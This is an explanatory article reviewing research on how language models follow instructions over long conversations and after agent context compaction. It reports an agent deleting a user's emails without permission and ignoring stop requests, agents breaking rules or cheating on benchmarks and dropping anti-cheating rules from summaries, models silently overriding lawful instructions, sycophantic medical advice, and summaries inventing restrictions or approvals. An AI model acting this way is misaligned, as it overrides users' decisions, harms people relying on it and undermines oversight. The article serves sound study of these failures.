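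The mediator recovered about three-fifths of the loss for each model. Simpler remedies helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Summarising the conversation raised its average to 54.7, and a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. So the main difficulty was probably working out what the facts meant for the task as a whole, rather than finding them.

The remedy works, but it doesn't settle the cause, because it both gives the working model a clearer request and removes the model's earlier answers from its context. The recap experiment suggests that removing the answers matters a lot, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o still did badly when they got a complete list of requirements after an old conversation. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a model the mediator's request while leaving the old replies in its context.

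Liu, Zhu and colleagues also make the stronger claim that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem. They argue that users leave things out, so the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify what the user wants. This surely happens in real life, but it can't explain these results, because a sharded conversation that runs to the end contains every piece, and models do well when they get the same pieces together.

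They support the claim by citing a nearly constant degradation of about 60 percent across the models in Laban and colleagues' results. But 60 percent is roughly the share of performance the models kept. The loss ranged from 34 to 50 percent, which is less uniform than the theory suggests.

Training can close most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave one copy of a model the whole task in a single message, and trained another copy to respond as the first did when the same information was spread over several messages. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

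In both accounts, the model guesses early and then treats the guess as settled. The intent account offers a plausible reason, which is that a user who says nothing about a guess seems to accept it. Laban and colleagues' account better explains why performance stays low after the user has rejected the earlier answers and restated everything.

### Newer models

The original experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The award committee discussed the age of the models and decided that the conclusions still applied to state-of-the-art models, according to *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026).

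Later tests mostly support that. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score in Liu, Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues repeated the six-task comparison with five models, including two more recent ones, and all five did worse with sharded instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4.

These losses look smaller than those in the original experiment, where GPT-4o lost about 28 points, but part of the difference comes from the method. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero and scored only the final answer, so the fairest comparison is between models within their study. There, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30 percent less than GPT-4o, so most of the loss remained. No comparable results appear to exist yet for GPT-6 Astra.

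Adding a search system that retrieves relevant text for the model doesn't remove the gap either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the gap with and without such a system, and the best search method had the largest drop. With six of seven search methods, models did better when the software searched with all the user's messages than with only the latest one. When it searches with only the latest message, the software ignores the earlier ones before the model reads anything.

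### Real conversations

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and say it does not directly measure how models behave with real users. They expect real conversations to go worse, since real users may never supply all the details. But real users also object when an answer is wrong, which the simulated user rarely did, so the effect in real conversations could be smaller or larger.

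Many real messages don't add to an earlier request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 27 percent opened a conversation and 40 percent made a new request. Another 27 percent asked the model to try again and gave feedback, the type most like a sharded message.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, also used real conversations and found that 36 percent of later messages made sense on their own. Models often replied about as well with only the previous exchange as with the full history.

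But when earlier replies did affect the output, they sometimes made it worse. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reply to messages in 150 WildChat conversations, and another model looked for errors that came from earlier replies. It found them in 104 of 729 replies (14 percent) and in 39 percent of the conversations. The most common type was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction, which is the reverse of recency bias. In another type, the model reused old code. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The new code kept a setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug.

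When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, none of the 96 errors they retested recurred, so length alone did not cause them. The test can't show much else, because unrelated text gives the model nothing to carry over.

Failures of this kind are only some of the problems in real conversations. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) examined 1,875 conversations that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems. A language model found a substantial problem in 72 percent of them, but fewer than half of those problems matched any of the benchmark's six types of multi-turn failure. Because of the filter, these figures don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

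Scores also fall in medical conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions and follow-ups from real patients, GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 by the second follow-up. GPT-4o fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2, so GPT-5's lead roughly halved. However, the follow-ups are different questions and may have been harder, which could explain some of the fall.

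## When a newer message should replace an older one

When a user reveals a task in pieces, most new messages add to the earlier ones. Some replace them, and the model has to tell the difference. Suppose the analyst preparing the client report first asked for figures in pounds and then switched to euros, and wants the subsidiary left out because the client is about to sell it. These four later messages need different responses:

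| Later message | Kind of message | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Use dollars instead of euros." | Explicit correction | Convert every figure to dollars |
| "The sale of the subsidiary has fallen through." | Event that implies a change | Ask whether to put the subsidiary back in |
| "The chart in pounds was easier to read." | Passing mention of an outdated value | Keep euros |
| "Please shorten the final section." | New request | Shorten it, keep euros and leave the subsidiary out |

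A model can't get all four right using only the order of the messages. If it always followed the latest message, it would go back to pounds after the remark about the chart, and if it always followed the earliest, it would ignore every correction.

### Explicit corrections

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle values that change. In its simplest test, a list updates one item's value several times, with unrelated lines in between, and the model must give the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost perfect when the value never changed. In lists of 20 lines, it scored 91 percent with two outdated values and 51 percent with eight. In lists of 80 lines, it scored 70 and 38 percent. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were outdated values of the right item. The outdated values caused the errors, and longer lists made them more frequent.

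Larger models can handle far more changes. With 64 outdated values in 320 lines, GPT-4o made seven errors in 50 attempts. With 256 outdated values, it failed on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first, whereas GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. A current model should be able to use the right currency after an analyst changes it once or twice.

Models still struggle when many changes depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked models what was in one slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly and ran out of space on another nine. Both got all 40 right when they saw only the final state. These logs test more than a preference for old or new text, because the model has to track a long chain of moves and one mistake can make later steps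 wrong.

### A passing mention of the old value

The main experiment used 1,200 artificial dialogues about a user's taste in meals, music and ways of learning. In each, the user changes one preference one to six times, then talks about other things. The final question names the preference and asks for its current value. In half the dialogues, the user also mentions the most recent outdated value shortly before the question and says they still think about it when comparing options.

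Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 47.1 percent in dialogues with one outdated value to 31.7 percent in dialogues with six. It fell much more when a remark near the question mentioned an outdated value. In dialogues with one outdated value, the model was right in 25 of 120 with the remark and in 88 of 120 where the old value appeared only far from the question. Across all the dialogues, it was right in 75 of 600 with the remark and 396 of 600 without it.

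Those figures overstate the effect of position because the two sets of dialogues also differ in content. The remark is an extra message, and it is ambiguous. A user who is "still thinking about" an old choice may be having second thoughts, and a careful human assistant might ask whether they are.

Guo and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, using two versions of a dialogue that differed only in the position of a statement that the old value no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B returned the old value 14.8 percent of the time when the statement was far from the question and 36.7 percent when it was near, which is recency bias in the strict sense. GPT-4o never returned the old value, so the bias is not universal.

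Multiple-choice tests may understate how often a model goes back to an old value in ordinary use. On an existing benchmark of changed preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70 percent whether it wrote its own answers or chose them from a list. But old preferences accounted for 82 percent of its errors when it wrote answers and 29 percent when it chose them.

### Why the old value wins

When Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated answer, its internal activity still contained the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from that activity just before the model answered. On these errors, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 85 percent, compared with 3 to 6 percent for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82 percent.

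Dokme and Heck had found that exact values were mostly unreadable just before a model acted. Two differences between the tests could explain the different results. Guo and colleagues' classifier chose among only 21 familiar values. It also read the network after a question that named the preference, when the network may have just retrieved the value.

The problem seems to be in how the model splits its attention between outdated and current values. Guo and colleagues measured the share of attention on a preference's values, old and current, that went to the outdated ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was about 1 point, which could be chance.

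Changing the network's internals gave stronger evidence. The researchers paired each failed prompt with a successful one in which the same earlier values belonged to other items and so no longer competed with the current value. They then copied the attention keys of those earlier values from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this closed about half the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. Copying the internal state from late layers closed 78 percent of the gap, while copying it from early or middle layers had no effect.

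A simple formula shows why more outdated values make errors more likely. If the current value's matching score is higher than every old value's by Δ, and there are k old values, then

current value's share of attention = 1 / (1 + k·e^(−Δ))

With Δ at 2, the current value gets 88 percent of the attention when it has one rival and 55 percent when it has six, even though no individual score changes. The formula describes a one-layer network that copies values in proportion to attention, so it illustrates the competition but doesn't predict a real model's error rate.

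Later text can also undo an update that the network handled correctly at first. In the tiny Pythia-160M, repairing the attention key for the newest value fixed 93 percent of errors when the question came immediately, but only 9 percent when the rest of the conversation, including a mention of the old value, came before the question.

In another test, repeating the current value just before the question helped all seven open models. Qwen2.5-7B went from 38 to 88 percent and Llama-3.1-8B from 42 to 65 percent. Steering attention directly toward the current value worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 89 percent, but hardly helped Qwen2.5-14B. Both methods require a program that has already identified the current value. An application could do that for a setting such as the currency used in a report, but recognizing that the reason for an exclusion has just disappeared would be much harder.

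### Events that imply a change

Users often mention an event without saying how it affects their earlier instructions. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a study of nine models on 27,720 test items. The models were nearly perfect when users stated that a preference had changed. When only an event implied the change, the models scored between 2.2 and 13.3 percent, while people scored 93.3 percent. Barlark is a website with articles written by a language model, so these figures are second-hand, and the article gives few details of the method.

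If the figures are right, they show models giving too much weight to an earlier statement. The scores were below chance, so the models were not guessing. They could also replace a preference when the user said so. A model with recency bias would have given the event too much influence, but here the event had almost none. According to Barlark, the best predictor of failure was how much the interaction emphasized the user's first statement. Some models' reasoning correctly identified what the event meant, but those models were no more likely to act on it.

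Presenting the items as ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, but it also led models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. The same model can therefore give an old statement too much weight in one setting and too little in another.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) found a similar but much smaller tilt. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per history. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. The model must choose which of five replies suits the user now. When the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies suits the old preference.

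If errors were spread evenly, a quarter of them would fall on the outdated reply. All 25 models exceeded that share, averaging 29 percent. They were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Scores were low in general, with a best of 52.8 percent, partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history.

The first statement in these tests is both the earliest evidence and the most explicit, and explicitness seems to matter more. In a version with shorter histories, Li and colleagues tested preferences within two weeks of their last mention, instead of at least 30 days later. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was 5.7 points, compared with 2.9 in a set of the longer histories. It should have been smaller with the shorter histories if distance were the problem.

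When the histories for 200 questions were cut down to the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 27 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. The models had the evidence but often failed to draw the conclusion from it.

Search software has the same difficulty. A message about a promotion doesn't mention how the user likes to receive advice, so a search for text about advice will probably miss it. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5 percent of questions, slightly less often than picking messages at random. Sending only the ten most recent messages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52 to 43 percent.

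Keeping an old preference after an event is often correct. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events they had planned. Only 17.5 percent of the events were followed by large shifts in several of the preferences people had expected them to affect. A model that treated every new job or house move as a change of taste would often be wrong.

The benchmark covers only changes that its designers built in, and people can usually identify those. Given the earlier preference and the conversation about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87 percent of 60 cases. For the client report, the failed sale removes the reason for leaving the subsidiary out, but the analyst may have others. Asking takes one message, while a silent guess either way could put the wrong figures in front of the client.

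### When the user pushes back

When someone repeats a view without adding new information, the model should give way if the matter is theirs to decide, but not if they are wrong about a fact. An analyst can choose a report's currency, for example, and the model shouldn't argue. But if the analyst insists that revenue rose when the accounts show a fall, the model should still report a fall, because the evidence hasn't changed.

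Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this with medical questions asked on a patient's behalf. They wrote 450 cases about children, older adults and animals, based on clinical guidelines. One model played a parent, adult child or pet owner, and the model under test played a doctor or vet. In some conversations the caregiver wanted a clinically worse option, and in others the caregiver asked neutral follow-up questions about the same case. A third model judged each reply.

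The comparison covers only cases in which the model's first reply to a neutral question was appropriate. Over five turns, every model gave inappropriate advice in more of these cases when the caregiver asked for the worse option than when the follow-up was neutral, with differences of 10 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7 percent of cases after the caregiver's first message, 42 percent after the second and 70 percent after the fifth, compared with 19 percent after five turns of neutral follow-up.

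The neutral conversations help separate the effect of deferring to the caregiver from the effect of a message's position. They also had a latest message at every turn, so the extra failures in the other conversations must come largely from what the caregiver wanted. At the first turn, the caregiver's wish was already in the latest message, but it changed the advice in only 2 to 8 percent of cases for all but the smallest model, so being last was not enough by itself. The biggest increase came at the second turn, when the caregiver had heard the advice and still wanted something else.

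The models had not necessarily lost track of the medical facts either. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 stated its clinical objections to giving acid-suppressing medicine to a baby who was spitting up, but it gave more weight to the caregiver's wish and offered the unnecessary medicine anyway.

Models also defer when there is no conversation. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor, a friend or a dog thinks the answer is B. A hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount. If that amount were 2, an answer with a 20 percent chance would rise to 65 percent, and one with a 2 percent chance to 13 percent. The models, all open, still shifted toward the hint when the prompt described its source as inaccurate.

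*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) found that models could favour an unverified claim when it came in a separate message. The models reviewed customers' requests against a sheet of verified facts, which stayed the same. The claim appeared either as a note inside the original request or as a follow-up after the model had answered "Noted." This design is better suited than the medical study to isolating the effect of a later message, because it keeps the claim's wording the same.

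Models seem to resist plain falsehoods more easily. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a study in which users kept repeating the same false statement to seven models. The models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, although some switched between accepting and rejecting it. Choices about care leave more room for judgement than the number of sides of a square, which may be why pressure affected them more.

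### Standing instructions that nobody has withdrawn

The analyst's rules still apply after the request for a shorter final section, however long the conversation gets. Few studies have directly tested whether models still follow a system prompt's rules after many turns when those rules remain in the context. The closest evidence is about users' preferences.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models would apply a preference from earlier in the conversation without a reminder. Without special prompting, most models did so less than 10 percent of the time after only ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. Prompting and retrieval helped, but performance still fell as conversations grew. Further training on such conversations improved performance considerably.

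More recent models can show the opposite problem. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a list of a user's preferences, then made the same request in two situations, one where a preference should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of the scored pairs.

In one case, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn coffee when given a set of options, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

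The two results are less contradictory than they look. Lu and colleagues placed the preferences in a labelled list and told the models to use them when relevant, and at most six exchanges separated the situation from the request. The 2025 study used newer models and left the preference in the conversation, where it was easier to overlook. Keeping the analyst's rules in a labelled list may therefore prevent some omissions, at the risk of applying the rules too widely. For example, the rule that excludes the subsidiary from the report shouldn't apply if the analyst later asks for a separate memo about that subsidiary.

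Models can recognise such exceptions and still ignore them. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, asked models to label each stored preference as one to apply or one to set aside. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99 percent of those it should have set aside. When it had to write a reply instead, a judge gave the same preferences 9.4 out of 10 for how strongly they showed up in the text. Telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards made it more likely to choose "apply", though it could still tell the two kinds apart about as well. Jang and colleagues reduced the problem by subtracting a constant from the model's tendency to choose "apply".

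Some other results show no steady decline. In *HorizonBench*, accuracy on unchanged preferences was 31.4 percent when users had expressed them within the past two weeks and 28.9 percent when at least 30 days had passed. Both scores are low, but time made little difference. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tracked what agents knew about environments that changed while they worked. At four successive checks after a change, agents still had right 89, 88, 90 and 91 percent of the unaffected facts they had known before it. By the last check, 19 of 20 models were better at retaining unchanged facts than at updating changed ones.

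Examples that contradict an instruction may weaken it more than a long context does. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) tested models on instructions that conflicted with a pattern built up in the text. Every model eventually followed the pattern, some much later than others. Reasoning before answering delayed the switch but did not prevent it. For the client report, a few unnoticed drafts that include the subsidiary could therefore do more harm than fifty messages about charts.

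A model may also disregard an instruction from the start, even when no later message conflicts with it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 43 percent of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 30 percent. The other 13 models averaged 6 percent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted to substituting its own judgement in three-quarters of cases.

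Tests of long conversations need a baseline for how often the model breaks the same instructions immediately after receiving them. If it breaks 40 percent of them immediately, a failure rate of 45 percent after fifty turns would be weak evidence that the conversation made it lose track of them.

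## What disappears when an agent summarises its own history

A model can weigh an instruction against later messages only if it can still read the instruction. An agent that has worked for hours often can't read it, because compaction has replaced the original messages with a summary.

### How compaction works

Most programs that run agents follow similar steps:

1. After each of the agent's turns, the program compares the number of tokens in the context with a limit. This is usually 90 to 95 percent of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
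2. At the limit, the program gives a language model the history and a prompt asking for a summary. This is usually the same model that is doing the task.
3. The program keeps the summary and discards the history. Some programs also keep the latest turns or the files in use.
4. The agent continues in a fresh context, which contains its system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Context Compaction* that summarising shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to roughly 550 tokens. Longer histories got only slightly longer summaries. On one set of transcripts, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000, so a one-line rule in the longer history competed with far more text for space in the summary.

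Suppose an agent writing the client report has filled its context window by reading the client's accounts. The summary might record who the client is, that the figures are in euros, that five of six sections are finished, and that the next step is to shorten the last one. That is enough for the agent to shorten that section well. But if the summary leaves out the rule about the subsidiary and the agent goes back to the accounts for a total, it will have no reason to exclude the subsidiary's revenue.

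### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison, Yue describes watching the agent delete email anyway, failing to stop it from a phone, and running to the computer it was working on. Yue said the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

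The same workflow had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks and gained Yue's trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The test could not have revealed the problem if that inbox never filled the context window.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. The screenshots also show Yue telling the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it kept running commands. Those were the newest messages in the conversation, so the loss of an older one can't explain why they had no effect. The program may not have passed them to the model while it was busy.

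Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an artificial inbox of 460 emails. They used OpenClaw's compaction prompt, and nobody in the simulation approved a deletion. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing. The researchers then continued from each of 20 summaries five times, with slightly different messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted email in 30 of these 100 sessions.

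Only 5 of the 20 summaries included the instruction to wait. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 sessions that started from those five summaries, and in 28 of the other 75. This difference supports Yue's diagnosis, although the overall deletion rate of 30 percent is a rough figure because five sessions shared each summary. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, so repeating the instruction did not guarantee that the agent followed it.

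### Removing a rule and putting it back

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the effect of compaction on nine rules and seven models. In one scenario, an office assistant has a rule against sending email outside the company. After a long series of harmless tasks, the user asks it to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program checks the address in the assistant's final action, so no person or model has to judge whether it broke the rule.

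No model broke a rule that was visible in the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 percent of runs. The rate was 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. In runs with no rule, the models took the forbidden action 47 percent of the time.

Chen also checked whether each rule was still in the summary. The violation rate was 0 percent when the rule had survived and 38 percent when it was missing. Those figures include runs in which Chen had tampered with the material to be summarised, but a recheck of 81 runs, most or all of them from ordinary compaction, gave 0 and 40 percent. Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes broke a rule that had survived, but it had many chances to do so in each session, while Chen's runs ended with a single action.

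A comparison like this can't prove that the missing rule caused the violations, because models that write poor summaries might also take more risks. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly. With the full history of 5,900 tokens, GLM-5.1 broke no rules. Given a summary without the rule, it took the forbidden action in 60 percent of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so the length of the history can't explain that result.

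In another test, one model wrote the summary and another continued from it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke a rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because it wrote good summaries, not because it was a more careful agent. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, not the agent. But the first row shows that the agent matters too. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33 to 93 percent depending on the agent. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but that gap is too large to be chance.

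Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company rules, such as writing all emails in English, and by 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Developers already train models to refuse requests that break general safety rules, so a model usually refuses them whether or not the rule is in its context. But a model would not learn from training to follow a company rule such as leaving a particular subsidiary out of a report.

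### Which instructions vanish

Wang and colleagues study what they call side constraints, which are standing instructions about how to do a task as opposed to what the task is. They distinguish five types:

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
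| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use only bullet points |

The analyst's rule about the subsidiary is an information constraint, and the rule about euros is closest to a preference.

The researchers wrote 15 such rules and inserted each into the first user message of 50 long transcripts of each of three kinds. They compacted the transcripts in eight ways, and another model judged whether the rule was still in the result. On average, 17 percent of the rules survived. That average covers a huge range, as these five methods show (percentage of rules retained):

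| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

In its prompt, Anthropic asks for whatever would help the model continue, such as the current state and next steps. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, which helped a lot in two of the three settings. Chat was probably so hard because Wang and colleagues built each transcript by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summary of a few hundred tokens can't cover them all, and a person might doubt that a rule from the first conversation still applied.

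The agent complied less often after losing the rules. In a test with six of the rules and working tools, gpt-oss-120b complied 73 percent of the time with the full transcript and 32 percent after compaction. The second figure was close to the 28 percent recorded when the transcript had never contained the rule. When the rule was added after the summary, the agent complied 99.7 percent of the time. Compaction therefore caused most of the failures, though the agent also failed to follow the rule in about a quarter of cases when the rule was still in the transcript.

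The results are less extreme for real instructions. Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints that programmers had written in requests for software changes, and no method they tried retained more than 28.6 percent of them. Yet when asked to choose between two courses of action, the model still picked the one that respected the constraint at least 80 percent of the time, perhaps because many of these constraints describe what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

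Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The next summary included 81 percent of the 269 requirements still in force when a session was compacted. The summaries omitted only 6.2 percent of feature requests, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of exclusions, such as files the agent was not to touch. These results are probably a better guide to everyday coding than the 17 percent, because the users gave the instructions as part of the work. They do not show how often the agents went on to break the missing rules.

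### Why the goal and recent work survive

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary concentrates on what the model needs to continue the task, which includes the goal and the next step. If the summary omits that a subsidiary is off limits, the model can still continue, but the result will be wrong. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the coding sessions, where feature requests define the next step and exclusions don't.

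The wording of the compaction prompt is only part of the problem. Salle and colleagues asked models to include constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every rule meant for the rest of the session. In the chat transcripts, retention rose from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for another open model, Qwen3-30B.

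A rule's position also affects whether it survives summarisation. With OpenClaw's prompt and the tool-use transcripts, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of the rules from the first user message, 57 percent of those from the middle and 80 percent of those from the last message. Unlike in the lost-in-the-middle pattern, rules at the start had no advantage. A rule for the whole session is equally relevant wherever the user gives it, so favouring later rules is recency bias in the strict sense, and it affects what later versions of the agent can read.

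Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to distance from the compaction prompt, which comes right after the transcript. When they halved the transcript to 50,000 tokens, retention rose by 23 points for rules at the start, 13 for rules in the middle and 1 for rules at the end. Their explanation predicts this pattern, since halving the transcript brings early rules much closer to the prompt and leaves late ones where they were.

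The main goal is usually in the first message too, so its position can't explain why it survives. One likely reason is that an agent repeats its goal as it plans and reports, whereas a user may state an exclusion only once. Repeating a rule helped in Wang and colleagues' tests, with most of the gain coming in the first ten repetitions. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent of the real programming constraints, because some agents had restated them while working.

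The work also preserves some information. A coding agent can reopen its files and see which features it has built, but the files don't record how the user wanted the agent to work.

### Good scores with missing rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do well by the usual measures. Salle and colleagues tested agents on three long benchmarks that involved reproducing machine learning research, rebuilding existing programs or training small language models. They varied how often compaction occurred by setting the limit that triggers it between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, even though the OpenAI models compacted 15 times or more per run at the lowest limit. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 for reproducing research at the higher limits and 0.38 at the lowest.

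The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating. The agent was not allowed to copy the original program, use the internet or base its version on the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The agent writes each new summary from a context that begins with the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary is unlikely to reappear in later ones.

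Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never lost all three, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 and lost all three in 80 percent of its summaries. These differences probably explain some of the increase over time. The OpenAI models compacted far more often than Opus, so the later points on the curve come mostly from models that dropped more rules from the start.

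In these runs, the agents began cheating before the first compaction, so they did not start because a summary had dropped the rules against it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have led the agents to leave the rules out, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to write it down.

The scores stayed high because the benchmarks test the finished product, and the agents could recover most of what they needed for it from their files. Testing this way is like reviewing the client report's prose, charts and arithmetic without ever having seen the opening brief.

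### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain instructions that were never in the history. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) gave small open models office and coding tasks, each with a hidden list of which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. The agent that continued after compaction did not see the user's request again, so it knew the task only from the summary.

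In one case, an agent was free to publish a draft on an internal wiki, but its summary listed requesting approval as the next step. In another, a colleague had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, and the summary still described the change as approved. On new tasks, invented or exaggerated restrictions appeared in 1.2 percent of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4 percent of those by gpt-oss-20b. False approvals appeared in 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively. The true rates are probably higher, because Chu's AI readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and two people who read a sample found cases that the AI readers had not confirmed.

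To find out whether these sentences affected the agent, Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler and reran the agent from the point of compaction. In the first set of tasks, replacing a false restriction cut the share of runs in which the agent asked for confirmation from 98 to 59 percent. The test Chu had planned in advance, on new tasks, found no clear effect. The agent asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs before the replacement and 119 after. A follow-up found a small effect that depended on a few tasks.

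The difference may come from how the restrictions arose. In the new tasks, most of them arose after the agent asked to publish in the wrong place and the system refused. The summary then recorded the refusal as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the agent without information about where it could publish. When Chu replaced it with the correct permission, requests fell to 43 of 148 runs.

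False approvals are more dangerous, because they can lead the agent to act without permission. In two sets of runs that Chu combined after seeing the results, replacing the false approval cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could be chance. The evidence is suggestive but comes from few cases and small models.

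Many of the invented restrictions in the first set began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had wondered in its reasoning whether the action needed approval, then presented the guess as a requirement in its summary. The system prompt had encouraged this by saying vaguely that some actions needed approval. Chu replaced that sentence with one saying that approval was necessary only where the rules or the user's request explicitly required it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent, and the agents asked for the approvals they did need about as often as before. The new sentence would be risky in an office where some approval requirements are customary but unwritten.

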